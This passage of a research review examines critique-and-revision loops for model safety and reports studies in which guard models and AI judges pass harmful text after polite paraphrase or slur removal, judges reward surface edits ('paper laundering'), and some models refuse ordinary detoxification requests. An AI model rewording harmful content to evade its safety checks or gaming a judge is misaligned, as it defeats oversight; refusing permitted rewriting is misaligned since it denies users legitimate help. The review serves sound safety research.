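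The study's weak point is that the same cost model decided when to stop revising and produced the scores, so a harmful answer that it scored as safe left the loop and counted as a success. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a study of AI judges on tasks such as following instructions, rules out using a judge to grade the repairs for a related reason. If the judge giving feedback and the judge giving scores make correlated errors, those errors look like improvement. The paper instead checks the revised answers with a program, which is possible for formatting rules but hard to imagine for hazardous information.

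The cost model labelled 95.6% of answers correctly on a standard test set. Its error rate of about 4.4% was roughly ten times Starling's final rate of harmful answers. The errors could go in either direction, and rewritten answers may be easier or harder to judge than those in the test set. Either way, the cost model is not accurate enough to distinguish a rate of 0.6% from one of 0.4%. The drop from 74% to 2% is much too large to be random labelling error, although the model could still systematically miss some harm.

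Kim and colleagues also counted how many answers contained no stock refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", from a fixed list. After one rewrite, 71% of Zephyr's answers contained none, while the cost model classified only about 5% of answers as harmful. So roughly two-thirds of all answers had no listed refusal phrase and were not classified as harmful. Many were surely good replacements. In an example from the study's rating form, the answer to a question about manipulating people gives advice on building honest relationships. But answers that only disguised harmful content, if there were any, would probably be in this group too, and neither the cost model nor the phrase list can identify them.

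Human raters compared the answers only on helpfulness, and they agreed so little (0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement) that Kim and colleagues called the results unreliable. The answers were also at most 128 tokens long, or about 100 words, which left little room for a detailed procedure in either the draft or the rewrite.

### Editing or discarding at answer time

*SafeBehavior* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that revises only doubtful answers. The system first refuses plainly harmful requests. If a request gets through, the model writes an answer and gives it a risk score from 0 to 1. By default, the system releases answers that score below 0.3, refuses those above 0.7, and has the model rewrite the ones in between.

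The scoring prompt allows only five values: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The model therefore rewrites an answer only if it scores exactly 0.5, which the prompt describes as borderline and in need of human review. An answer with "minor concerns" scores 0.25 and is released unedited.

Zhao and colleagues model the rewrite on how people approach uncomfortable topics in "more indirect or euphemistic ways", but they also want it to keep the useful information and remove the harmful parts. These aims conflict when the information is hazardous, because a euphemism that readers understand still conveys the harmful information. The actual rewriting prompt is stricter, since it puts safety above the user's intent and requires removing or rewriting anything risky.

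Zhao and colleagues tested five kinds of jailbreak on two open models. The attacks succeeded 16% to 84% of the time without a defence, and at most 8% of the time against the full system. When they tested the stages separately, rewriting was the least effective. Attacks succeeded 10% of the time on average with rewriting alone, 6% with only the check on requests, and 3% with only the check on answers. Combining the two checks without rewriting brought the average to about zero.

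This fits the idea that editing an answer leaves more harmful content than refusing does, but the comparison is imperfect. The rewriting stage normally handles only borderline answers, and here it ran without the checks designed to come before it. The study counts an attack as successful if the response is "aligned with" it, but this definition doesn't specify who or what decides that. The study also doesn't measure what a reader could learn from the answers counted as safe.

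Another approach is to discard harmful text while the model is still writing. *Think Twice, Generate Once* (Phan, Li and Lei, 2025) introduced Progressive Self-Reflection, in which the model pauses every 32 tokens and compares the probabilities it gives to the words "harmless" and "harmful" as descriptions of the text so far. If "harmful" is more likely, the system deletes everything back to the last point that passed and has the model continue from there, or returns a safe fallback. Everything left in the answer has passed the model's own check, so the amount of harmful content that remains depends on what the check misses, not on how thoroughly the model edits.

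Without checks, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 77.5% of one set of harmful requests. This fell to 11.1% with a single check and to 5.9% with checks to the end of the answer. Each check covers a longer stretch of text than the last, and the text changes only if a check fails, so these are not rounds of revision in the usual sense. The model's scores on mathematics and general knowledge barely changed.

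The method did much worse where the model was poor at recognising harm. On a set of attacks based on language games, the share of unsafe answers fell only from 88.6% to 46.2% for Llama, even with checks throughout, and from 95.8% to 84.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the system can act only on what the underlying model recognises as harmful. In describing their experiments, they report violation rates but do not name the judge. Like Zhao and colleagues, they do not measure partial disclosure.

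Nearly all the models in these experiments are small, and none is close to the most capable current models. Bai and colleagues found that models get better at identifying harm as they become more capable, so current models should miss less of it. These results don't show whether current models are also less likely to keep harmful content and add a warning.

### Whether anyone has measured the information

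No published study appears to have measured how much hazardous information a reader could still get from an answer after each round of revision. The experiments above count harmful answers or score how harmless an answer seems, and only a few report results for successive rounds.

*Statutory AI* (2026) compares critiques based on legal norms with critiques in the style of Constitutional AI. Language models, including GPT-5, judge whether the revised answer "still contains harmful content". This is a more direct test of whether harm remains than a preference score. But the judges give only a yes or no and see only one revised version, so the results don't show how harmful content changes over successive revisions.

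*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) had models revise their answers to test questions up to five times, and calculated how much information about the correct answer each revision added. Nearly all the gain came in one revision, and those after it added almost nothing. *PAIR-SAFE* (2026), which revises a chatbot's replies in mental health conversations, found a similar pattern in the quality of counselling. The first revision fixed clear faults such as excessive questioning, while later ones mostly made the wording more generic.

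Both are analogies, since neither study tried to remove dangerous knowledge from a text. As in the work of Bai and colleagues and Kim and colleagues, the first revision produced most of the improvement. For hazardous information, though, little change in later rounds could mean either that the first revision removed everything, as in the shoplifting example, or that the model doesn't detect the harm that remains.

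Some of the material for a direct test already exists. Bai and colleagues published sample answers with all four critiques and revisions, and Kim and colleagues released their code and results. A researcher could ask readers of each successive version questions about the original draft and see at which round, if any, they can no longer answer.

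## Harmful text that critics fail to recognise

Revision is likely to leave in any harm that the critic fails to detect. Most research on what critics miss concerns hate speech and abuse. This research applies to hazardous information only by analogy, but the analogy is fairly close when the harm comes from what a text claims rather than how it is worded.

### How a critic reaches its verdict

Many critics are classifiers trained on texts labelled toxic or harmless. A classifier calculates the probability that a text is toxic and flags the text if the probability exceeds a threshold, often 50%. Training adjusts this calculation to match the labels, so a classifier can learn any pattern that predicts them. Suppose 1,000 training comments contain a certain swearword and annotators marked 950 of them as toxic. A classifier that treats the word as proof of toxicity labels 95% of these comments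 correctly without learning anything about what they mean. It will often misclassify friendly comments with the word and hostile comments without it.

Other critics are general language models. A developer gives the model a description of harmful content and a text to judge, and the model returns a label or a score. This kind of critic has a much broader knowledge of language, but it has also learned which words tend to appear in harmful text.

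Guard models combine the two approaches. They are language models trained further to label requests and answers as safe or unsafe. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) gives the example of a guard model that scored the refusal "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" at 0.41, where 1 is safe, and so labelled it unsafe. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that refusals in two widely used training sets almost always carry a harmless label, so refusal wording can affect how a guard model labels the rest of a text, though more varied training data reduces the effect.

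Critics also differ in how much weight they give a single word. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025) compared seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences and found that their verdicts on identical content differed markedly. Some sentences praised a group but referred to it with a slur. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation tool treated these as harmful, while other systems went by the overall sentiment, according to the Annenberg School for Communication.

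A moderation tool's verdict can depend heavily on particular words. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested AutoMod, the moderation tool of the streaming site Twitch, by sending over 107,000 comments to private test streams. At its strictest setting, AutoMod flagged 22% of the hateful messages, but only 6.8% of those from two collections of implicit hate, which expresses hostility without openly hateful words. When the researchers added slurs to messages it had missed, AutoMod caught all of them. It also blocked up to 89.5% of harmless messages that used sensitive words to teach or encourage people. Shukla and colleagues note that Hartmann et al. (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, found both kinds of error in most of the commercial moderation services they tested.

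AutoMod has to judge live chat almost instantly, so a slower critic may do better. But a rewrite that only removed the slurs would often get past a critic like AutoMod.

### Hostile text without hostile words

Wen, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models*, measured how often five classifiers missed implicitly hostile replies that human annotators had judged toxic. The best of the five, a prompted language model, missed 58% of them. Google's Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation tool, both widely used, each missed 97%. On a collection of openly offensive tweets, the prompted model missed only 6% and Perspective 14%, although OpenAI's tool still missed 73%.

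Retraining fixed much of this problem. Wen and colleagues trained a small classifier on 4,000 labelled replies and an older collection of abusive conversations. It caught 82% of the toxic replies in one test set and 79% in another, while a similar classifier trained only on the older data caught 36% and 10%. But the new training examples came from the same sources as the test replies, so the classifier might do worse on implicit hostility from other sources. Wen and colleagues also don't report how often the retrained classifier flagged harmless replies, so its higher catch rates could come partly from flagging more text overall.

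These classifiers are now old, but newer ones still have the problem. Two language models trained on *ParsHate* (2026), a collection of Persian hate speech, both scored 84 out of 100 on explicit hate, but 3 and 6 on implicit hate. These are F1 scores, which combine the share of hateful texts that a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Implicit hate makes up only 7% of the hateful examples, which may be too few to learn from. It accounted for about 31% of the hate that one of the trained models missed and about 22% of what GPT-5 missed, but GPT-5 raised more false alarms on figurative language.

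Pinneri and Louizos tested how rewording affects six guard models from three families. A small language model paraphrased each answer several times, then discarded the versions it judged to have a different meaning. Depending on the guard model, 36% to 75% of the answers it confidently labelled unsafe had at least one paraphrase that it labelled safe. Fewer than 1% of the answers it confidently labelled safe had a paraphrase that it labelled unsafe. The 36% to 75% range is rough, because the paraphrase check made mistakes and figures of exactly 50%, 60% and 75% suggest that few answers were in the unsafe group. The result still matters for critique loops, because they also give a harmful text several chances to pass.

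One example is a proposal to shut people with mental disabilities away from society. The guard model LLaMA Guard gave the proposal a safety score of 0.26, but gave a more polite version 0.87.

Stronger general models outperform dedicated tools in some tests, though not reliably. *ThinkingGuard* (2026) tested images combined with text. On hazards that viewers must infer, specialised moderation systems averaged below 0.25, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged between 0.64 and 0.68. *Distributed Implicit Harm* (2026) tested models on real social media videos. In one set, Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 33% of the implicitly harmful items and GPT-5.4 detected 12.5%, although they passed 96% and 100% of the harmless ones. Extra guidance in the prompt raised detection only to 35% and 19%. Newer models have replaced these, and judging a video is harder than judging a paragraph, so a current model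 reading a rewritten answer would probably miss less.

### Running the loop on a toxicity score

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) used Perspective as the critic in a loop. A language model continued 1,000 harmless openings from a dataset designed to draw out toxic text. Perspective scored each continuation, and the critique gave the highest-scoring category and its score, for example 39% toxicity of insult. The model then rewrote the text up to four times, stopping once the overall toxicity score fell below 10%.

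The researchers generated 25 continuations of each opening and measured the share of openings with at least one continuation that scored above 50%. For ChatGPT, the loop cut this share from 19.2% to 4.0%. When ChatGPT scored its own text instead, the share rose slightly, to 22.3%.

Gou and colleagues conclude that a model needs outside feedback to reduce toxicity. But Perspective also produced the final scores, which gave the version that used Perspective as its critic an advantage. The experiment shows that the loop can lower Perspective scores, but a low score is weak evidence that a text is harmless, since Perspective missed nearly all the implicit hostility in the study by Wen and colleagues.

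### Lowering toxicity while keeping the meaning

A loop that only has to lower a toxicity score could replace every text with a remark about the weather. Text detoxification therefore adds a second goal, which is to keep the original meaning. AEGIS, the system by Park and colleagues mentioned earlier, pursues both goals as follows:

1. A detector marks the harmful parts of a text and grades each as lower or higher in intensity. It drops any part shorter than two tokens (words or pieces of words) and any that it is less than 60% sure about. It also predicts which group, if any, the text targets.
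2. A small language model receives the text with this information and rewrites it.
3. The detector, now acting as the critic, checks the toxicity of the rewrite and its similarity to the original. The similarity measure, BERTScore, compares numerical representations of the words in context.
4. If either score misses its threshold, the language model criticises its own rewrite and tries again, up to three times.

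The same detector guides the rewriting and scores the result for toxicity, so a harmful claim it misses is left out of the rewriting instructions and may also have little effect on the final score.

Park and colleagues compared the full system with simpler versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took no part in the rewriting, also rated the results from 1 to 5.

| Version | Similarity | Toxicity | Gemini: meaning kept | Gemini: toxicity removed |
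|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite without marked parts | 0.82 | 0.84 | 1.87 | 4.37 |
| Rewrite with marked parts | 0.90 | 0.35 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| Marked parts and further rewrites | 0.88 | 0.25 | 3.19 | 4.66 |

The full system did best on both measures of toxicity, but the results for the simpler versions conflict. Marking the harmful parts cut the toxicity score by more than half, yet slightly lowered Gemini's rating of how much toxicity had been removed. Park and colleagues calculated the toxicity score partly from their own detector, so some of the fall may reflect the removal of whatever the detector marks.

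The two goals are compatible when the text is a rude complaint. One Korean example says that some people don't even know what they did wrong and then calls them "leftist bastards". AEGIS deletes the insult and keeps the complaint.

The exclusion proposal is different because its meaning is hateful. The polite version expresses the same idea, so it should score well on similarity, and LLaMA Guard rated it as safe. If the critic in a detoxification loop had the same weakness, the loop would stop and accept a text that still calls for shutting disabled people away. The reviser would have followed its instructions exactly but only disguised the harmful content.

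*LLM in the Loop* (2025), which describes a pipeline that rewrites a text and then checks its content and toxicity, states that some toxic texts cannot be made non-toxic without changing their meaning. The prompt in *Text Detoxification* (2025) nevertheless requires removing all attacks, bias and discrimination while preserving the original meaning. One of the prompt's examples changes the meaning by replacing a claim that the Catholic Church welcomes unrepentant rapists more readily than married gay people with a different accusation, "The church is full of unrighteous people".

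Similarity scores don't reliably enforce the rule either. The earlier AEGIS rewrite that made disabled people "a part of society" reversed the original claim but kept most of the words. *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?* (Park, 2026), a follow-up by AEGIS's lead author, describes a similar rewrite that changed "That was a dumb comment" to "That was a thoughtful comment" but kept the advice to think before speaking, so the criticism no longer made sense.

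In the follow-up, 31 people compared two kinds of rewrite for 60 texts: a narrow one, which changed only the marked harmful words, and a broader one, which could change the whole sentence. People preferred the broader rewrite for 39 texts and the narrow one for 15, with no clear preference for the rest. For example, the narrow rewrite of an obscene insult removed the swearword but still called the person "a waste of space". The broader rewrite was "You don't seem to be contributing much right now", and 25 of the 31 people preferred it. People who chose broader rewrites most often said that the narrow ones left too much harm, while those who chose narrow rewrites most often said that the broader ones changed too much.

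An automatic score has to settle this trade-off in advance. Park combined the two goals as:

Q = λ × (reduction in toxicity) + (1 − λ) × (similarity to the original)

On 30 of the texts, the narrow rewrite won 86.7% of the comparisons when all the weight was on similarity (λ = 0), but only 23.3% when it was all on toxicity (λ = 1). The formula doesn't determine the right weight for a particular text. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini weren't good substitutes for human judges either. They also preferred the broader rewrites overall, but on individual texts they agreed with the human majority about as often as expected by chance.

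### Changing the meaning openly

*DetoxLLM: A Framework for Detoxification with Explanations* (Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan, 2024) deals with the conflict more directly. Its system explains why a text is toxic and rewrites it, changing the meaning if necessary. A separate detector then checks whether the two versions mean the same thing, and the system warns the user if they don't. The detector was right 83% of the time.

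If the detector doesn't warn that a rewrite has changed the meaning of a hateful claim, the claim is probably still there. A critic for hazardous information could make the same comparison, but object when the rewrite is too close in meaning to the harmful part of the draft.

Khondaker and colleagues also tested DetoxLLM on implicit hate from ToxiGen, a machine-written dataset, using texts that people had rated above 3 out of 5 for toxicity. Two classifiers classified DetoxLLM's rewrites as non-toxic more often than those of ParaDetox, an earlier system that often just deletes strong words. DetoxLLM's rewrites also stayed similar to the originals. It could have achieved these scores by removing the implied attacks or by restating them politely. One of the classifiers was trained on ToxiGen, and a classifier of that kind missed 75% of the hostile replies in the study by Wen and colleagues.

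Human raters provide better evidence, though from a different sample of 200 texts. On texts that no one could make harmless without changing their meaning, DetoxLLM produced 55% less toxic output than ParaDetox. So DetoxLLM seems to remove some hateful meaning as well as hateful words. Khondaker and colleagues still warn that implicit hate can lead it to produce toxic text.

### Critics trained on meaning

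Developers can train a critic to respond to meaning. Pinneri and Louizos had each guard model score all the paraphrases of an answer, chose one target score for the group, and trained the model to give every version that score. Using the average as the target made the models rate texts as safer and reduced their accuracy. A more cautious target worked better. With the larger LLaMA Guard, the average share of answers whose label changed under at least one paraphrase fell from 45% to 25%. Accuracy on a separate safety test improved for five of the six models, and the score of the polite exclusion proposal fell from 0.87 to 0.25.

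The training made some models less consistent on unfamiliar styles, such as legal language and pirate talk. The larger LLaMA Guard labelled at least one paraphrase unsafe for 10% of the answers it had confidently rated safe, up from 6% before the training. This share also rose for two other models and fell for three. Some of the new unsafe labels may be correct, because the original answers were counted as safe only on the basis of the model's own high score.

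More context can help too. *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (2026) describes a system in which the critic can consult other AI agents about the community that a message concerns. The system caught 75% of implicit hate on average, compared with 42% to 59% for prompting alone. It also did better on a measure that gives equal weight to harmful and harmless messages, so it wasn't just flagging more of everything. It still missed stereotypes that take broader social and political knowledge to recognise. In a critique loop, the most useful context may be the original request and the draft, because the critic could then check what the rewrite has kept.

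Better training does not always increase false alarms. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) trains a small model on explanations as well as labels. The best version of the model reached an F1 score of 92.91 on a test of harmless requests that contain alarming words, ahead of the much larger Llama Guard 2 and 3. However, the test did not include rewritten answers.

Even a low rate of false alarms can affect many texts. Suppose 100 of 10,000 drafts are harmful, and a critic flags 80% of these but also 5% of the harmless ones. The reviser then receives 80 harmful drafts and 495 harmless ones. If it tends to replace whole answers, as in several of the earlier experiments, most of the answers it replaces will have been harmless.

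The reviser can also be overcautious. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) found that nine models refused between 3% and 32% of requests to detoxify hate speech. If a model refuses to rewrite a rude complaint, the writer doesn't get a version that keeps the complaint and removes the insult.

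## How repeated rounds favour text that satisfies the critic

In a critique loop, the critic's errors also determine which texts leave the loop and which are rewritten again. A toy calculation near the start showed that this sorting alone can concentrate harmful text among the approved answers. A fuller version that separates obvious from disguised harm shows why extra rounds don't fix this.

### An illustration with 100 drafts

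Suppose, with invented numbers, that we start with 100 overtly harmful drafts. The critic flags 95% of overtly harmful texts, 30% of texts whose harm is disguised, and 5% of clean texts. The reviser rewrites every flagged text. Of its rewrites, 60% are clean, 30% are disguised and 10% are overtly harmful.

At the first check, the critic wrongly passes 5 drafts and sends 95 to the reviser. The table shows what can then happen to each rewrite.

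| Kind of rewrite | Chance that the reviser writes it | Chance that the critic passes it | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 60% | 95% | 57% |
| Disguised | 30% | 70% | 21% |
| Overtly harmful | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |

In total, 78.5% of rewrites pass and 21.5% go back to the reviser, where they face the same odds again. Once every text has passed, the 95 rewritten texts have therefore split in the ratio 57 : 21 : 0.5:

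- clean: 95 × 57 / 78.5 ≈ 69
- disguised: 95 × 21 / 78.5 ≈ 25
- overtly harmful: 95 × 0.5 / 78.5 ≈ 0.6, plus the 5 drafts that passed at the start, or about 6

The critic has now approved all 100 texts, and 31 of them are still harmful.

This calculation does not include the number of rounds. About 20 texts are still in the loop after one rewrite, and about one is after three. Extra rounds clear this backlog, but they don't change the disguised texts that have already passed. Having the critic reread those texts would help if its misses were random, but if it has a blind spot, it will probably miss the same texts again.

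A better critic makes much more difference. If it catches 90% of disguised harm, the chance that a rewrite is disguised and passes falls from 21% to 3%. About 10 harmful texts then remain instead of 31, of which 4.7 are disguised and 5.8 are overtly harmful.

The illustration assumes that the reviser's odds never change. In a real loop, the reviser usually receives the critique, so its later rewrites may move towards text the critic rates highly. Wahi distinguishes this adaptation to a fixed scorer from selection, and the 100 drafts illustrate only selection.

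### Essays that improved mainly in the judge's view

The best-known experiment on adaptation is a 2024 study by Pan and colleagues, which used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long since replaced. The researchers began with 23 college application essays written by people. In each of five rounds, a model acting as judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 and gave written feedback, and the same model acting as author rewrote it. They used four settings that varied how much of the history each role could see, so each model produced 92 series of essays. Three human graders scored every version with the judge's rubric, and no grader saw two versions from the same series.

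With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which stalled and then fell in the last round. The judge and the human graders agreed that grammar and punctuation kept improving, but the human scores for depth, detail and style either levelled off after one round or eventually fell. GPT-4 also scored its essays too generously, but the gap was smaller and the human scores rose in the later rounds.

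This experiment tested essay quality, not safety. It shows that a critic's approval can increase without a matching improvement in the text, but it doesn't show that repeated critique and revision would hide dangerous content.

Pan and colleagues also describe a study by another group in which a model repeatedly revised tweets to make them more engaging. The tweets also became more toxic, as judged by simulated human raters, because nothing in the goal of engagement discouraged toxicity. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, warns that repeated refinement without a security target can make code less secure, and that a loop may worsen one quality unnoticed while it improves another. In one experiment the review covers, feedback that listed security flaws raised the share of secure programs over three rounds. A critic for hazardous information therefore needs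 to look for that information specifically, because a general request for a better answer could make the answer more useful to an attacker.

### What the critic should see

Pan and colleagues also had a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 score each essay without the preceding conversation, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. Both judges were the same model, so a fixed blind spot can't by itself explain why the judge inside the loop gave such high scores, and the conversation must have contributed.

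The gap between judge and graders was significant only when both roles saw the same number of earlier rounds. It appeared when both saw just one round and grew when both saw three. At least for GPT-3.5, whether the roles shared the same history therefore mattered more than how long that history was.

One possible remedy is to run the critic in a separate context. Song (2026) tested this in *Cross-Context Review*, using Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 pieces of code, documents and scripts, each containing five planted errors. A reviewer in a fresh session had an F1 score of 28.6 out of 100, compared with 21.7 for a second review in the original session. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1, which was not significantly different from the fresh session. An earlier version of the paper claimed that the fresh session outperformed the single review too, but Song withdrew that claim after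 excluding a run whose records could not be verified. Even with a separate context, the reviewer found only about 27% of the planted errors.

Earlier verdicts can also make a critic too strict. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, gave eight models 20 fixed texts to score from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and included a low score from a previous attempt. That score was drawn at random, so it carried no information about the text, but seven of the eight models still gave lower scores on average. The share of texts reaching the pass mark fell by 22 percentage points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 14 for GPT-4.1. A warning to ignore the earlier score did not reduce the effect in the one pairing of model and task tested.

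This matters for loops because the critic rescores only texts that failed, so an earlier score in the prompt will usually be low. A stricter critic may catch more disguised harm, but it will also send more clean answers back for rewriting. The same study found that an earlier wrong label made models more likely to repeat the mistake when classifying real business data.

A critic that sees only the rewrite has a drawback too, since it can't compare the rewrite with the request and the draft. A reasonable compromise would be to show it all three texts but withhold earlier scores and critiques. None of these studies tests that arrangement on harmful content.

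### Evidence from newer models

Studies from 2026 find a weaker form of the same effect in newer models, mostly when AI systems review scientific papers. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) gave a model a paper and an AI-written review, and had it rewrite the paper once. They call this "paper laundering" because the rewriting was meant to raise the score without improving the science. Across 60 papers and 24 combinations of prompts and models, AI reviewers raised their scores by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale.

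GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 rewrote the papers, and those two models and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed them. Scores rose even when the rewriter and reviewer came from different companies, although GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more. Most of the changes were stylistic, but some rewrites added interpretations that the papers' results did not support.

Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026), in *Review Arcade*, object that the prompts in that study did not limit the rewriter to cosmetic changes. They ran a stricter version for ten rounds on 984 papers, with Qwen3.6-35B as both reviewer and editor. After the cosmetic edits, 36% of papers scored higher than at the start and 22% scored lower. When the same model reviewed the unedited papers again, 27% scored higher and 28% scored lower, so the edits had a real but small effect. A looser prompt modelled on the one by Baumann and colleagues had no significant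 effect, and a prompt that allowed the editor to invent evidence did less well than the cosmetic one.

Neither study had people grade the edited papers, so some of the edits may have made the papers clearer. Nobody appears to have repeated the essay experiment with human graders and one of the strongest current models. The available evidence suggests that newer models still reward surface changes, but it does not suggest that their judgments drift as far from human ones as GPT-3.5's did.

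Repeated rounds can also produce real improvement. Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *AppliedScientist*, built a system that revised 30 papers over five rounds and could change the code and run new experiments as well as edit the text. The AI reviewer that gave it feedback kept no memory of earlier versions. A separate AI reviewer that gave no feedback also scored the later versions higher. The system resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in how the research was carried out, but only 2 of 18 in the underlying idea.

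The second figure is low partly because the system had to leave each paper's central contribution unchanged. Similarly, a reviser that must preserve the main point of a harmful answer can fix the details but not the part that causes the harm. The separate reviewer is a useful check on the scores, but it was another AI model and could have shared some of the first one's errors.

Ordinary refinement also tends to change style more than substance. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes a study in which nine models revised their own literary translations. Most of the gains were in fluency, style and terminology, while accuracy improved less consistently. The revisions moved the text towards the reviser's usual way of writing instead of correcting the draft's errors. The survey reports that almost all new systems now base their critiques on an outside signal, such as running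 the code or searching for a source, but there is no equally simple test for hazardous information.

### Models that overlook their own mistakes

Using one model in both roles creates a further problem, because the model may not correct an error in its own writing that it would correct in someone else's. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. The "blind spot" is:

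1 − (success rate on errors in its own answer) / (success rate on the same errors in the user's message)

A model that corrects 80% of errors in the user's message but only 28% of the same errors in its own answer has a blind spot of 65%, which is the relative drop between the two rates. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. These were older models, and the open ones did not reason at length before answering.

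Most critique loops place the draft in a new prompt, so they resemble the condition in which the error comes from somebody else. The blind spot applies more directly to a model that drafts and corrects itself in a single output. But when Tsui also collected errors that models had made naturally and failed to correct, and showed them to the same models as another person's work, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Some of the remaining errors were probably beyond the models' knowledge, and a new prompt can't fix that.

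Models also tend to prefer their own writing. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions. Each ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 positions. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that this preference persists when models score against specific criteria and is stronger when a model recognises its own text. When a model repeatedly rewrites a human comment, each revision makes the text more like the model's own, which could improve its score even if the harmful claim remains. However, these studies measured quality, and models might not favour their own text as much when judging harm.

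### Using a different model as the critic

A critic from another developer should at least avoid self-preference, but it can still make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then the rate at which both are wrong is:

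p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected if the errors were independent. The second is the extra overlap that comes from the models failing on the same claims.

The researchers compared pairs drawn from 15 open models, mostly by training simple classifiers to tell true claims from false ones using the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, choosing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

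The 100-draft illustration shows why the benefit is so small. Suppose the loop adds a second critic that also misses 70% of disguised texts, and a text must satisfy both critics. If their errors were independent, they would both miss 49% of disguised texts. With a correlation of 0.36 they both miss 57%, and with a correlation of 0.26 they both miss 54%. If the same correlations apply to clean and overtly harmful texts, about 23 disguised texts remain in either case, compared with 25 for a single critic. The second critic cuts the number of overtly harmful texts from about 6 to 2, so it is useful against occasional slips but does little about a weakness that both critics share.

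Larger panels have the same limitation. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on language tasks and estimated that together they provided only about as much information as two independent votes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of automated judge and found that both failed in the same places, even with each vendor's higher-tier models. In a training experiment, *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) found that a panel of three model families accepted 55% of the errors that a model had learned to get past its own judge.

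Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more similar among accurate models and among models from the same developer, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes become more alike as capability rises. A more capable critic should make fewer mistakes, and this affects the formula's result more than a modest change in correlation does. But its remaining mistakes are more likely to be ones a second capable critic would also miss.

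### What another round adds

A developer could instead have the critic review the text again. Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, had Claude Opus 4.6 review the same 30 texts twice, with the second review coming after it questioned a separate session acting as the author. A single review found an average of 2.6 of the five planted errors and raised 5.2 false alarms. With the second round, these figures rose to 3.0 and 8.5. A second review that started afresh found 3.1 errors but raised 9.7 false alarms. Song matched comments to errors differently this time, so the scores are not comparable with those from the earlier experiment.

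Song concludes that one round is best, because later rounds push the reviewer to invent problems once it has found the easy ones. The objection about young children in the fourth critique of the earlier shoplifting example looks like a case of this. But for hazardous information, missing an error can be much worse than raising a false alarm. A second review that finds more harm could be worthwhile if a person checks its objections, but less so if every false alarm automatically triggers another rewrite.

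Revision can make a good answer worse. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had 29 open models revise their answers without any new information. On yes-or-no reading questions, revision lowered accuracy for 20 of the 28 models tested. Results on mathematics were better, but a net gain could hide right answers that revision had made wrong. Llama-3.1-8B corrected 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled 19% of its right ones. Its accuracy still rose sharply because only 17% of its original answers were right.

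If those two rates stayed the same in every round, accuracy would settle at 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.19), or about 65%, where each new round would spoil as many answers as it repaired. A loop that always rewrites could reach a similar balance with harmful content, removing it from some answers and restoring it to others. Stopping when the critic approves protects clean answers from further rewriting, but it also accepts answers whose harmful content is only disguised.

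Other results are more favourable to revision. Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, found that the *Self-Refine* method raised average accuracy on all six sets of questions they tested, by 1 to 22 percentage points. Models already trained to reason gained little. The questions had known answers, so the researchers could check directly whether the revisions were right.

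### Round limits, refusals and outside checks

A low limit on rounds would probably lose little of the improvement, since most of it came from the first rewrite in the experiments described earlier. In *PAIR-SAFE*, allowing up to four revisions gave no statistically significant gain over one.

How safe the limit is depends on what the system does with texts that are still flagged when they reach it. In the 100-draft illustration, about 20 texts are still flagged if the loop stops after one rewrite. If the system releases them anyway, 43 of the 100 final answers are harmful. If it refuses instead, 25 are harmful, and the refusals block only about 3 clean answers. Letting the loop run until everything passes gives 31 harmful answers, but it also gives 69 clean ones, compared with 54 when the system refuses.

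Refusing every flagged draft at the start would let through only the 5 harmful drafts that the critic missed, but it would produce no clean answers. This rule looks attractive here because every draft in the illustration is harmful. In ordinary use most drafts are harmless, so it would mainly refuse harmless requests flagged by mistake and dual-use requests that deserve a partial answer. Refusing only after a rewrite fails is a reasonable compromise.

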